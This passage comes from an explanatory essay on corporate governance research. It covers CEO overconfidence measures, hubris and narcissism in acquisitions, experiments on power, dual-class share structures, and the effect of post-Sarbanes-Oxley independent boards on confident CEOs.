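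The Longholders had received lower grades for listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill, organisation, keeping commitments and having a strong network. Psychologists have linked most of these weaknesses to overconfidence. Longholders also scored lower on a combined measure of general ability, which fits Kruger and Dunning's finding that less competent people overestimate themselves more.

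Earlier research suggests that overconfident people should be calm under pressure and quick to act, but the Longholders had lower grades for both. They also had lower grades for creativity, which is odd if overconfident CEOs are better innovators. Perhaps such CEOs are better at funding other people's ideas than at coming up with their own.

With only nine Longholders, one or two unusual people could change the averages. The ten or so characteristics on which they scored lower aren't separate pieces of evidence, because candidates who got a low grade on one usually got low grades on others. The low scores might even mean that the Longholder measure identifies less able CEOs who forget about their options or manage their money badly. Kaplan and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test of investment and cash flow. Longholders' investment still depended more on cash after the researchers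 controlled for ability, so the measure seems to capture something else as well, though the basic result was significant only at the 10% level.

They also used companies' profit forecasts to separate the two parts of overconfidence. CEOs whose companies forecast higher profits than they achieved had many of the same weaknesses as Longholders. CEOs whose companies forecast a single figure rather than a range, which may indicate too much certainty, did not. This supports the view that the option measure captures expecting too much rather than underestimating risk.

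### CEOs who change companies

If holding vested options reflects a lasting trait, CEOs should keep doing it when they change companies. Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek, in *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, followed US executives who worked for two companies between 1996 and 2014, with at least three years of data at each. Of 35 CEOs, 57% counted as overconfident at one company but not the other, as did 258 of 635 executives (41%).

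The 57% of CEOs whose labels differed between companies is no better than random labels would produce. If each CEO got the label at each company with probability p, regardless of who they were, the share with different labels would be 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. With only 35 CEOs, however, the true figure could easily be 45% or 70%.

The overconfidence label also varied with how well the company was doing. The same executives held their options where the company had a higher Tobin's Q (2.4 compared with 1.8) and more cash flow, and exercised them where prospects were weaker. Bayat and colleagues conclude that conditions at the company drive the decision and that repeated holding does not measure overconfidence. They also found that the relationship between company characteristics and executives' options changed during the financial crisis, which a fixed trait would not explain.

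However, part of this pattern may be automatic. An executive can hold an option that is 67% in the money only if the share price has risen by at least 67% since the grant, and Tobin's Q rises with the share price. An overconfident executive whose company's shares haven't risen can't get the label. Malmendier and Tate avoided this problem by including only CEOs who had such options. Among those CEOs, a higher Q made late exercise slightly less likely, the opposite of what Bayat and colleagues found. Bayat and colleagues repeated their test for years when executives had some exercisable options of positive value, and 7 of 15 CEOs still changed labels. But those options may have been far less than 67% in the money.

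They also tested mainly Holder 67, because few executives stay at two companies long enough to hold a ten-year option almost to expiry at both, which made testing Longholder impractical. Their evidence therefore counts more against Holder 67, and later studies that estimate it from rough data, than against Longholder. But nobody has shown that Longholders remain Longholders when they change companies, as the theory requires.

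Other measures haven't solved the problem. Hill, Kern and White compared seven measures of executive overconfidence in 2014 and found that they don't all measure the same thing, according to Bayat and colleagues. The option studies give reasonable evidence that CEOs who bet heavily on their own companies manage them differently. It is less certain that these CEOs are too confident, or that they would behave the same way elsewhere.

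### Performance on average

The largest review is more favourable to overconfident CEOs than the acquisition results are. In *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues (2022) pooled 199 studies and found that companies with overconfident CEOs perform better on average. This was partly because overconfident CEOs took more strategic risks, and companies that took more of these risks did better. The relationships were generally stronger where managers had more discretion, as is also the case for CEO power.

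This is compatible with bad acquisitions. Overconfident CEOs may lose money on takeovers and make more of it back through research and expansion.

Culture may matter too. Another meta-analysis, *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, found a stronger relationship in assertive and individualistic cultures, and in those more comfortable with uncertainty. Most of the studies above cover only the US, so their results may not apply elsewhere.

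Pooling many studies reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't remove a bias that many of them share. A CEO can become a Longholder only if the company's shares have risen a lot, so successful companies are more likely to have a Longholder CEO. Some of the link between overconfidence and performance may therefore come from how researchers measure overconfidence. Failed companies may also be missing from the data, as in Adams and colleagues' sample.

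A good average result is also a poor guide to the worst cases. Suppose 100 overconfident CEOs each take a gamble that has a 60% chance of doubling the company's value and a 40% chance of destroying the company. On average, the companies' value rises by 20%, but about 40 companies are destroyed. A shareholder who owns a little of each would gain overall, but an employee who depends on one company could lose their job.

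### Are founders more overconfident?

Founder-led companies had the most variable results in the 1990s, and it was unclear whether this was because founders are hard to overrule or think differently. Founders are likely to be overconfident. Most new companies fail, so people who judge their chances realistically may never start one, and the founders who run large companies have seen their optimism rewarded.

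Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) compared founder-CEOs with hired CEOs at companies in the S&P 1500, a US index that excludes the smallest companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in conference calls with investors, and were more likely to issue profit forecasts that turned out to be too high. They also held their options in ways that suggested they thought their companies were undervalued.

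The forecasts are the most convincing of the four kinds of evidence, because they can be checked against what happened. Founders often run young companies whose profits are hard to predict, but this alone should make their forecasts too low about as often as too high. Optimistic language may be only salesmanship. The option evidence is harder to interpret for founders, because a founder who has already sold shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars can afford to take chances with some options. All four kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, which makes it more credible than any one of them would alone.

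Malmendier and Tate's older data show no such difference. Founders accounted for 17% of CEO-years both in the full sample and among those that Holder 67 marked as overconfident. But the sample covered only the largest companies, where founders are fewer and have usually been in charge for a long time. Holder 67 is also the measure that Bayat and colleagues found so unstable.

If boards tend to promote overconfident executives, as Banerjee and colleagues found, then the hired CEOs in these comparisons are already more overconfident than most managers, and founders are more overconfident still.

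A founder is therefore likely to believe more strongly in the plan and to be better able to overcome opposition to it, and these should reinforce each other. To separate the two effects, a study would have to compare equally confident founders whose boards differ in how easily they can overrule them, which none of these studies did.

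## Hubris, narcissism and whether power itself distorts judgement

Powerful CEOs may have been overconfident before they got the job, or years of getting their own way may have made them so. A board can try not to hire overconfident people, but that won't help if the job itself damages a CEO's judgement. Researchers have studied this through the concepts of hubris and narcissism. Hubris is an exaggerated self-belief that success, praise or power is supposed to feed, while narcissism is a stable personality trait that combines an inflated self-view with a need for admiration. The terms overlap in practice. The review *The dark and bright sides of hubris* counts both Malmendier and Tate's work on overconfidence and a well-known study of narcissism as research on hubris.

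### Why the winning bidder pays too much

The economist Richard Roll proposed in 1986 that hubris could explain many takeovers, an idea known as the hubris hypothesis. If a listed company's market price is right and a merger would create no new value, any buyer who values the company above that price is mistaken. Buyers who value it below the market price make no offer, because shareholders would refuse less than that price. So the only buyers who bid are those who overestimate the company's value.

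Suppose a company is worth $100 million and trades at that price. A potential buyer's estimate of its value is right on average, but the errors have a standard deviation of $10 million. Half the time the estimate is below $100 million and the buyer makes no offer. In the other half, the estimate is on average $8 million too high. Competition makes this worse because the winner generally has one of the highest valuations, as *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A* explains. With five such buyers, the highest estimate is on average $11.6 million too high. The winner may pay less than its estimate, because it only has to outbid the runner-up, but the runner-up's estimate is also about $5 million too high on average.

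A careful buyer would realise that winning would suggest its own estimate was too high, and would bid less. Hubris, in Roll's sense, is trusting the estimate anyway. These buyers can make that mistake even though none of them wants to build an empire or is biased in the way that Malmendier and Tate's overconfident CEOs are. Roll thought that CEOs rarely learn to correct it because most make only a few large acquisitions in a career.

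CEO power should make the problem worse. If five executives with independent errors average their estimates, a single buyer's average overestimate falls from $8 million to $3.6 million. If a company whose CEO decides alone competes with four companies that average in this way, it will have the highest estimate about 33% of the time, rather than the 20% an equal share would give. Most of the deals it wins will be ones it has overvalued.

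The hubris hypothesis predicts that a buyer's share price will fall when the deal is announced, and studies in the 1980s commonly found such falls. *Bidder Hubris and Founder Targets* (Nagarajan, Schlingemann and colleagues, 2012) notes that researchers frequently attribute them to overpayment. But investors also reacted badly to acquisitions by Gormley and Matsa's protected managers, who seem to have been trying to avoid risk. A fall in the share price suggests that investors dislike a deal, but it isn't evidence of why the CEO made it.

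### Press praise and acquisition premiums

In 1997, Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick looked for more direct signs of hubris in 106 large acquisitions. They used three indicators: the buyer's recent performance, recent media praise for its CEO, and the CEO's pay relative to that of the second-highest-paid executive, which they took as a sign of self-importance. Buyers that scored higher on any one indicator, or on the three combined, paid higher premiums. According to *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), a blog post by a former colleague of Hayward's, each highly favourable article about the CEO was associated with a 4.8% higher premium, or an extra $48 million on a $1 billion acquisition.

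The link between hubris and premiums was stronger when the board had a high proportion of insiders and when the CEO chaired it. But combining the top titles made no clear difference to share returns in Adams and colleagues' full sample. Perhaps chairing the board matters mainly when the CEO already wants to overpay and someone else would otherwise have objected.

Shareholders lost more when the hubris indicators and the premium were higher. This counts against the innocent explanation that successful, admired CEOs can afford to pay more because they can get more out of the companies they buy, since their shareholders should then have done at least as well as others. It is harder to rule out that a company with excellent recent results has overpriced shares, which would probably have fallen without any acquisition.

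The evidence on praise is also mixed. *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016) reports that celebrity CEOs tend to pay smaller premiums, and pay larger ones only when their company's performance has differed from the industry average. Celebrity CEOs may be protecting their reputations, which is similar to Gong and colleagues' explanation for why powerful CEOs avoid uncertain deals.

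### Narcissism and extreme results

Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick tried to measure narcissism as a lasting trait in *It's all about me* (2007). They studied 111 CEOs of US computer hardware and software companies from 1992 to 2004. They combined five indicators from public records into an index because CEOs rarely agree to take personality tests.

| Indicator | How they scored it |
|---|---|
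| Photograph in the annual report | 4 points if the CEO is alone and the picture fills more than half a page; 3 if alone but smaller; 2 if with other executives; 1 if there is no picture |
| Press releases | How often the CEO's name appears per thousand words |
| Interviews | How often the CEO uses "I", "me", "my" and similar words |
| Cash pay | CEO's salary and bonus divided by those of the second-highest-paid executive |
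| Other pay | The same ratio for shares, options and deferred income |

Companies whose CEOs scored higher for narcissism changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results were more extreme, both good and bad, and fluctuated more from year to year, but on average were neither better nor worse than those of other companies. In the press release *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007), Chatterjee and Hambrick attribute this to narcissists' tendency to "gravitate to bold and highly visible choices", while other CEOs make gradual improvements. Someone who chooses projects for the attention they attract will pick some very good ones and some very bad ones, so average performance need not change.

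This pattern, which comes from an industry where executives have a lot of discretion, matches what Adams and colleagues found for powerful CEOs. The index was measured before the results, so good results can't explain the large photograph. A board might still choose a narcissistic CEO because the company is about to attempt something drastic.

In a later study, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) examined how CEOs react to "capability cues", recent events they might take as evidence of their own ability. Good results and praise should make a CEO bolder, and bad results should make one more timid. Narcissistic CEOs responded less than others to their company's recent performance and more to public praise. If that is right, a bad year may not restrain them much as long as the press still praises them.

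### What the indicators really measure

The narcissism index became the standard tool in this research, although Cragun, Olsen and Wright identify five methods in *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*. Chatterjee and Hambrick found some early support for the index when they asked five security analysts who knew the industry to rate 39 of the CEOs for narcissism. The ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the index, but the analysts had presumably seen the same press releases and interviews.

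Later experiments found at most a weak link between the index and a standard narcissism questionnaire. In one, 601 people played the part of a CEO, choosing their own photograph, pay and press quotes, and then took the questionnaire. The correlation between their index and questionnaire scores was 0.26, so the questionnaire accounted for about 7% of the variation in the index. Among 97 real managing directors and CEOs, mostly from small and medium-sized companies, the correlation was 0.15, which could easily be chance. The same people also scored differently on the index depending on whether their imaginary company had just had a good or a bad year, though the change went in opposite directions in the two groups. These experiments don't settle whether the index measures narcissism, because choosing a photograph for an imaginary annual report is not the same as running a company for years.

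A more basic problem is that a CEO's scores on different indicators often don't match. If the indicators all reflect one trait, a CEO who scores high on one should usually score high on the rest. A review of 43 studies found that only six, covering about 5% of the CEOs, met the usual minimum standard for consistency among the indicators.

*Are Narcissistic CEOs All That Bad?* describes a more direct approach, in which Tayan and his colleagues asked 182 company directors to rate the personalities of 179 CEOs they had worked with. The typical CEO scored only 2.1 on a seven-point narcissism scale, and 18% scored above 4. The more narcissistic CEOs earned 2.1 times as much as the second-highest-paid executive, compared with 2.3 times for the others, so the pay ratio may not indicate narcissism at all.

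Their companies' shares did much worse, with a median return of 4% a year against 27% for the rest. That conflicts with Chatterjee and Hambrick's finding of no average difference, but it is weak evidence because directors knew how the shares had done when they filled in the survey, and a CEO's self-regard is easier to forgive when returns are high.

Another problem with the pay ratio is that other researchers use almost the same number to measure power. A CEO who earns three times as much as anyone else at the company would count as powerful in a study that used the pay slice, as self-important in Hayward and Hambrick's, and as narcissistic in Chatterjee and Hambrick's. The size of the CEO's photograph may also depend on whether employees feel able to ask for a smaller one. Some of the extreme results that researchers attribute to narcissism may therefore be evidence about CEO power.

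### How narcissistic CEOs steer the board

Researchers almost never see how a CEO persuades a board, but for a 2024 article in the *Strategic Management Journal*, Christopher Tuggle, Cameron Borgholthaus, Peter Harms and Jonathan O'Brien obtained transcripts of board meetings at 88 listed US companies with 197 CEOs. The transcripts cover 1994 to 2015, and the researchers used software to judge whether directors discussed risk-taking in positive or negative terms (Dolan, 2024, *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking*).

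Boards with more narcissistic CEOs discussed risk more positively, and boards that did so later spent more on risky projects. The link between narcissism and positive discussion was stronger when the CEO also chaired the board. A chair can decide who speaks and invite outside experts who favour the CEO's plan. A summary by the Strategic Management Society adds that the chair can also choose where the board meets, which might help the plan.

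If this is how it works, directors who are independent on paper can still share the CEO's errors, and the board will correct fewer of them even though every director still has a vote. CEOs may also get like-minded directors by helping to choose them. INSEAD Knowledge's *When CEO Narcissism Spreads* describes research in which narcissistic CEOs favoured new directors with personalities like their own.

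The transcripts are much better evidence of what happens in a boardroom than a list of directors. But a promising project would produce both a cheerful discussion and a large budget, whatever the CEO's personality. The study also measured narcissism with photographs, press releases and relative pay, so it has the same problem of separating narcissism from power. Only 88 of the more than 1,900 companies in the initial pool had enough data, and those 88 may be unusual.

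### Experiments on power

Psychologists can assign power at random, so they can rule out the possibility that confident people sought it. In the most common method, the recall task, some participants write about a time when they had power over someone, and others write about a time when someone had power over them or about what they did yesterday. The researchers then compare the groups' judgements.

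*Power, optimism, and risk-taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) found across five studies that people who felt powerful were more optimistic about risks and took more of them, for example by revealing more of what they wanted in a negotiation. Their optimism about the risks, rather than belief in their own ability, explained the effect. The effect was weaker when powerful people felt responsible, so it might be weaker for CEOs too.

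Power may also make people think they control things they don't. Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues (2008) found this in three experiments in *Illusory Control*. In one, participants predicted the roll of a die and chose whether to roll it themselves or let someone else do it, which makes no difference to the odds. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll, compared with 58% of the low-power group, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008). *Power and overconfident decision-making* reports five experiments in which power led to overconfident decisions that lost money.

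*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) is the work most relevant to companies. It linked power to more confidence, less use of advice and less accurate judgements. If a CEO stops listening to colleagues, the company loses the benefit of averaging several people's opinions, even if its formal structure stays the same.

These results seem to fit together, and a large meta-analysis supports them. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) summarises it as showing that power makes people bolder and increases their attention to rewards more than it reduces their attention to threats. But pooling studies doesn't correct a flaw that many of them share, and the recall task may have a serious one. Someone who has just written about being powerful may guess what the researchers expect and behave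 accordingly.

Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, tested this on 1,632 people. Half did the recall task or a neutral version. The others were in groups where one person had real power, deciding how to share lottery tickets among five others, while an observer had none. Asked later to pick the study's topic from a list, 39% of people in the recall groups correctly chose power increasing risk-taking, compared with 20% in the ticket groups.

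Khademi and colleagues then measured risk-taking in three ways.

| Measure | Difference that power made |
|---|---|
| Describing oneself as a risk-taker, from 1 to 7 | About 4% higher |
| Pumping up a virtual balloon that earns more as it grows but pays nothing if it bursts | No clear difference |
| Choosing between a sure payment and a 50% chance of $7 | No clear difference |

Power slightly changed what people said about themselves but had no detectable effect when money depended on their choices. With this many participants, the balloon result makes an increase in risk-taking of more than about 8% unlikely. A small effect is still possible, but it would be much smaller than the early experiments suggested.

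Other attempts to repeat this research have had mixed results. Ranehill et al. (2015) repeated an experiment on "power poses" with 200 people instead of 42. The poses made people feel more powerful but did not make them take more risks. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the usual methods did not even make people feel more powerful in two of three studies. Lammers et al. suggest that the recall task works only for people who can easily remember having power, which might explain some of the failures. By contrast, Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska (2022) again found in *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* that power increased financial risk-taking, especially among people whom they had also made optimistic.

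So the experiments are weak evidence that power causes overconfidence. They also do little to show that it doesn't, because handing out lottery tickets for a few minutes has little in common with running a large company for ten years. If power changes people, it probably does so through years of deference and success, which a laboratory can't reproduce.

### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that long-held power can produce something like a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. Ordinary personality disorders appear by early adulthood and persist, but this one would develop only after someone gains power and would usually fade after they lose it. Owen and Davidson thought it most likely in leaders who had been overwhelmingly successful, had held power for years and faced few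 constraints.

Owen and Davidson listed 14 symptoms of hubris syndrome, including contempt for advice, excessive confidence in one's own judgement and a loss of contact with reality. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including at least one of the five they consider unique to the syndrome. Seven of the 14 are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder. After examining a century of US presidents and British prime ministers, they concluded that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had developed the syndrome.

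This is an interesting hypothesis, but the evidence for it is poor. Owen and Davidson worked from the public record and knew how each leader's decisions had turned out, and a leader who ignores advice and wins is usually called determined rather than hubristic. It is also hard to tell whether power changed a leader's character or only let it show, since a junior minister with the same contempt for advice has to hide it. None of the leaders they studied was a CEO. Supposed examples from business include Enron and WorldCom, but *The origin of failure* (2017) describes the attribution of those failures to hubris as anecdotal.

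### Do confident people gain power, or does power change them?

The evidence that confident people gain power is fairly good. Banerjee and colleagues found that companies tend to promote overconfident executives to CEO, and PsyPost's *Narcissists make their way to CEO positions faster than their counterparts* reports a similar result for narcissism. The nine Longholders in Kaplan and colleagues' study received their low grades for listening and openness to criticism before they became CEOs.

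Selection alone could make narcissists much more common among CEOs than among managers. If 5% of managers were narcissists, and each was four times as likely as other managers to become CEO, about 17% of CEOs would be narcissists even if power never changed anybody. That is close to the 18% in the directors' survey, although the survey's cutoff isn't a clinical one and the real odds of promotion are unknown.

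Researchers need to follow the same person over time to show that power changes people. Matthew Billett and Yiming Qian followed CEOs through their acquisitions from 1980 to 2002. According to Newswise's *Researchers link questionable mergers to CEO arrogance*, a CEO's first acquisition left the buyer's value essentially unchanged on average, but later ones reduced it by 1.5%. Billett and Qian concluded that CEOs become overconfident through experience. A CEO whose first deal succeeds by luck may credit skill and pay too much for the next one.

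That is better evidence of change than anything from the laboratory, but success, rather than power, may have changed these CEOs. They may also have bought the best targets first, leaving worse ones for later. A stronger test would be to assess the personalities of all the finalists for CEO jobs, reassess them five years later, and compare those who got the job with those who narrowly missed out.

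If power steadily damaged judgement, long-serving CEOs should do worse than new ones. The evidence in the earlier sections mostly suggests the opposite. Companies with longer-serving CEOs did better after acquisitions, and Zou and colleagues found that they took less risk. This may be because boards dismissed the CEOs whose judgement got worse, leaving only the good ones in the data. Owen and Davidson's hypothesis would then apply mainly to CEOs whom nobody can dismiss, and the usual samples include too few of them to test it.

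## What restrains a chief executive: removal, independent directors and risk officers

The obvious remedy when a CEO's judgement fails is to replace the CEO. If the directors refuse, shareholders can replace the directors, or a buyer can take over the company. In the theoretical model in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, a board that acts in shareholders' interests fires CEOs who are far too confident or far too timid.

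All of these routes depend on shareholders' votes, so a CEO who holds most of the votes can block every one of them.

### How dual-class shares work

Dual-class shares let a founder keep most of the votes while owning a small part of the company. Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founder owns 15 million class B shares with ten votes each, and outside investors own 85 million class A shares with one vote each. The founder has 150 million of the 235 million votes, or 64%, but receives only 15% of any dividends. In general:

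founder's share of votes = k × s / (k × s + 1 − s)

Here s is the fraction of all shares the founder owns, and k is the number of votes each of those shares carries when every other share carries one vote.

| Founder's share of the company | Votes if every share has one vote | Votes if the founder's shares have ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% |
| 15% | 15% | 64% |
| 30% | 30% | 81% |

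If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs just over 9% of the company for a majority of the votes, and can sell any shares above that without losing control of who sits on the board. If a bad decision then destroys $1 billion of value, a founder with 15% of the company loses $150 million and the other shareholders lose $850 million. With one vote per share, the founder would need to own more than half the company for the same control, and would bear more than half the loss.

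Unequal voting rights are becoming common. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) studied 3,290 companies that listed their shares in the US between 2000 and 2025. The proportion with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. SpaceX's listing in June 2026, the largest on record, left Elon Musk with about 42% of the economic interest and more than 80% of the votes.

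Adams and Ferreira describe the recent wave of dual-class listings as concentrated in venture-backed, founder-led technology companies. That is right when measured by the share of companies listing with unequal votes or by the value of the listings. From 2013 to 2025, 38% of technology companies listed with unequal votes, compared with 23% of others, and in several recent years dual-class companies made up about 95% of the value of technology listings. Founders were CEOs at 61% of the dual-class technology companies when they listed, compared with 43% of the single-class ones. But most listings are outside technology, and so were about 70% of the dual-class companies since 2013.

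Dual-class companies do not always have a dominant CEO. Adams and Ferreira cite work by Field and Lowry on listings from 1988 to 2017. The CEO controlled less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of the dual-class companies, and a parent company held the high-vote shares at about 22% of the dual-class companies.

### Entrenchment or vision

Critics of dual-class shares worry about entrenchment, where managers keep their jobs however badly they perform. A founder with most of the votes can replace any director who objects and block any hostile takeover. The founder may then use the company for personal ends or continue with a plan that everyone else can see has failed. Losing money may not deter the founder much either, because the founder bears only a small part of the losses.

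Defenders of dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes, reply that good projects can look bad for years. Suppose a founder can choose between a project worth $100 million that makes a profit within a year and one worth $300 million that loses money for the first four years. Investors can't easily tell a slow success from a failure, so they may replace the founder in the second year. A founder who expects this will choose the smaller project. Chemmanur and Jiao built a model of this kind in 2012, in which unequal votes free a talented founder to choose the long project but also let an untalented one put in little effort. In the model, well-regarded founders choose dual-class shares in industries where long projects are worth most.

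Nobody can write a rule that protects only the founders who are right, and those founders wouldn't need protection if investors could tell them apart from the others.

Adams and Ferreira also describe a less familiar argument that unequal votes can make it easier to replace a controlling founder. If each share has one vote, someone who would run the company better may have to buy a very large stake from the founder, who knows more about its value and may hold out for too high a price. When a few high-vote shares carry control, the buyer and founder have a smaller stake to negotiate over. In a 2015 model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner, separating votes from ownership makes efficient changes of control more likely for this reason.

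The logic is sound, but it seems a poor description of a founder who wants to stay. In the simplest version of the model, the founder cares only about the company's value and willingly steps aside for someone better. An overconfident founder would also care about the company's value but would sincerely believe that nobody better exists. In addition, high-vote shares at many companies lose their extra votes when the founder sells them, which prevents the buyer from acquiring control as cheaply.

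### Whether dual-class chief executives stay longer

Adams and Ferreira find no evidence that CEOs stay longer at companies with dual-class shares, although the answer depends on how one counts. CEOs should stay longer at these companies if dual-class shares entrench them.

Adams and Ferreira found that, among companies that had listed by 2015, CEOs who had left had served an average of 5.61 years after the listing at dual-class companies and 5.21 at single-class companies. For founders, the averages were 7.54 and 6.00 years. Including companies that listed later reverses the overall result, to 3.95 years at dual-class companies and 4.66 at single-class companies, but this comparison is misleading because dual-class listings are newer on average. A company that listed in 2021 can contribute a CEO who left after two years but not one who left after ten.

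They prefer a method that uses all the companies and allows for CEOs who are still in office. For each year after the listing, they estimate the chance that a CEO who has lasted that long will stay another year, then multiply these chances together. If 10% leave in the first year and 10% of the remainder in the second, 81% are left. A CEO who listed a company three years ago and still runs it counts in the first three years and then drops out of the calculation.

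| CEO at the time of listing | Single-class: expected years in office out of the first ten | Dual-class: expected years in office out of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| All CEOs | 6.53 | 6.24 |
| Founders | 7.12 | 7.25 |
| Non-founders | 6.14 | 5.38 |

Among founders, the difference in tenure between those with and without extra votes is about seven weeks, with a margin of error from six months shorter to nine months longer. The sample is large enough to detect a difference of a year. Founders stayed 1.12 years longer than other CEOs over the decade, a statistically clear difference. Long tenure therefore seems more closely linked to being a founder than to having extra votes.

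That is reasonable evidence that dual-class shares don't routinely keep CEOs in office. It is much weaker evidence about the cases that worry people most, because the calculation stops after ten years and only 21 founders in the data, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, were still running a dual-class company 11 or more years after it listed. The reversal among older listings also deserves some weight, since only older companies can have long-serving CEOs, but the comparison of founders who left includes just 35 at dual-class companies.

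Aran, Broughman and Pollman matched 79 dual-class companies, whose shares carry unequal votes, with similar single-class ones. The median CEO lasted 5.6 years after the listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class ones. Acquisitions accounted for the whole gap, because buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and only 16% of the dual-class ones. In a typical year, about 7% of CEOs at both kinds of company left for other reasons. Poor performance appeared to explain as many of the departures at dual-class companies as at single-class ones. So unequal votes may weaken the threat of takeover without stopping boards from replacing the CEO.

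Even if founders with most of the votes left office at the same rate as other CEOs, that would not show that they are equally easy to remove. Directors may force one CEO out, while a founder may choose to leave after tiring of the job or making enough money. Tenure is also a poor measure of how freely a CEO can act while in office. Adams and Ferreira suggest that this freedom may matter more than ease of removal, citing their earlier finding with Almeida that founders' companies have more variable results.

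### Effects on value and risk

Adams and Ferreira consider the effect of dual-class shares on company value unresolved, as they did when they surveyed the research in 2008. A study of listings in the 1990s found that dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative to their earnings than single-class companies. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones that listed between 1980 and 2019, and found that the dual-class companies were initially valued more highly. At the end of the first year, Tobin's Q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of 14%. From the seventh year on, the dual-class companies were valued at a discount.

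The early premium appeared only at companies whose founder-managers were under 49, which fits the idea that investors will pay for a founder's vision while it is new. Another possibility is that when many investors want a company's shares, it can get both a high price and unequal voting rights. Comparing decades is also difficult, because family-owned media companies were prominent among dual-class companies in the 1990s, whereas founder-led technology companies are now.

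One compromise is a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set time. The figures from Cremers and colleagues support a limit of seven years or more. But founders who control their companies are the least likely to accept such a clause. Kim and Michaely found that only 15% of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had voluntarily given up unequal votes by the end of that period.

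Researchers have studied how dual-class shares affect a company's value much more than how they affect its risk-taking. Agency theory predicts that a protected CEO will be cautious, but dual-class shares also let a CEO sell most of a large stake without losing control, and a CEO with less to lose may be bolder. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka studied 142 US companies that switched to unequal votes between 1978 and 1998. Where insiders then sold at least 2% of the company, the volatility of profits rose from below the industry's usual level to about that level. This suggests that the insiders had been too cautious for diversified shareholders while most of their own wealth was in the company. The study doesn't show what happens when someone who already likes risk gets the extra votes. The companies also chose when to switch, and the insiders when to sell, so other changes at the companies may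 explain some of the rise in volatility.

### Independent directors and the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

Most bad decisions don't justify firing anyone, and directors can do more good by stopping a bad plan before the company carries it out. Independent directors are freer to object, which could help restrain even an honest CEO who is overconfident. In the earlier example, an overconfident CEO with 60% of the influence over acquisition bids made them $12 million too high. If directors reduced that influence to 40%, the excess would fall to $8 million.

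It is hard to test whether independent directors have this effect, because companies choose their own boards. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led to rules that removed some of that choice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, and made executives certify the accounts personally. New stock exchange rules required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that had to change to meet these standards can be compared with those that already met them.

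The reforms did change boards. Linck, Netter and Yang studied 8,000 public companies and found that board committees met more often afterwards. Directors were also more likely to be lawyers, consultants, financial experts or retired executives, and less likely to be current executives of other companies.

Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, used the reforms to test whether such boards restrain overconfident CEOs. In a 2014 version, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, they analysed about 22,000 company-years from 1992 to 2012. Their measure of confidence was the average gain per share on the options that a CEO could exercise but hadn't, divided by the share price. A CEO holding options with an exercise price of $50 when the shares trade at $100 scores 0.5. They also identified the top quarter of CEOs by this measure each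 year. The main equation was, in outline:

investment next year = a + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × (confidence × after the reforms) + effects of other characteristics

The coefficient b₁ measures how strongly confidence was linked to investment before the reforms, and b₂ measures how much that link changed afterwards. In comparisons between companies in the same industry, b₁ was 1.88 and b₂ was −1.40, so the link weakened by about three-quarters. Within the same company over time, it weakened by 63%.

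| Outcome | Change at companies with confident CEOs after the reforms | Companies that already met the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in buildings and equipment | Link with confidence 63–74% weaker | No clear change |
| Market risk (beta) | About 0.11 lower for the top quarter of CEOs | No clear change |
| Company-specific risk (variance) | About 4% lower for the top quarter of CEOs | Also fell |
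| Tobin's Q | Higher | No clear change |
| Dividends | Higher | Also rose, by most definitions |

The most important check is in the last column, where investment didn't clearly change at companies that already had independent boards. The collapse of the technology boom just before the reforms should have affected those companies too. That collapse could otherwise explain the cuts, because a CEO with very valuable options in the 1990s was probably running a fast-growing company, and such companies would have cut back in 2002 under any law.

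This check is weaker than it looks. Only about 7,500 company-years had data on whether a company already complied, and an effect is harder to detect in a smaller sample, so "no clear change" may partly reflect a lack of data. A better test would be whether the changes in the two groups differed significantly from each other.

The evidence that boards made companies' results less variable is also the least convincing, and is considerably weaker than the evidence that they restrained spending. If independent directors stop a CEO's mistakes, we would expect company-specific risk in particular to fall. It fell by only 4%, and it also fell at companies the reforms hardly touched.

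The restraint seems to have helped shareholders. Tobin's Q and profits both rose at companies with confident CEOs, which suggests that the directors mainly cut wasteful spending. Acquisitions by these CEOs also did better over the long term, although investors' first reactions hardly changed. The rise in profits is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can raise profits for a few years by postponing useful spending or using favourable accounting. *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, found that overconfident executives were more likely to face lawsuits from shareholders, and that the reforms reduced this risk. Favourable accounting therefore probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

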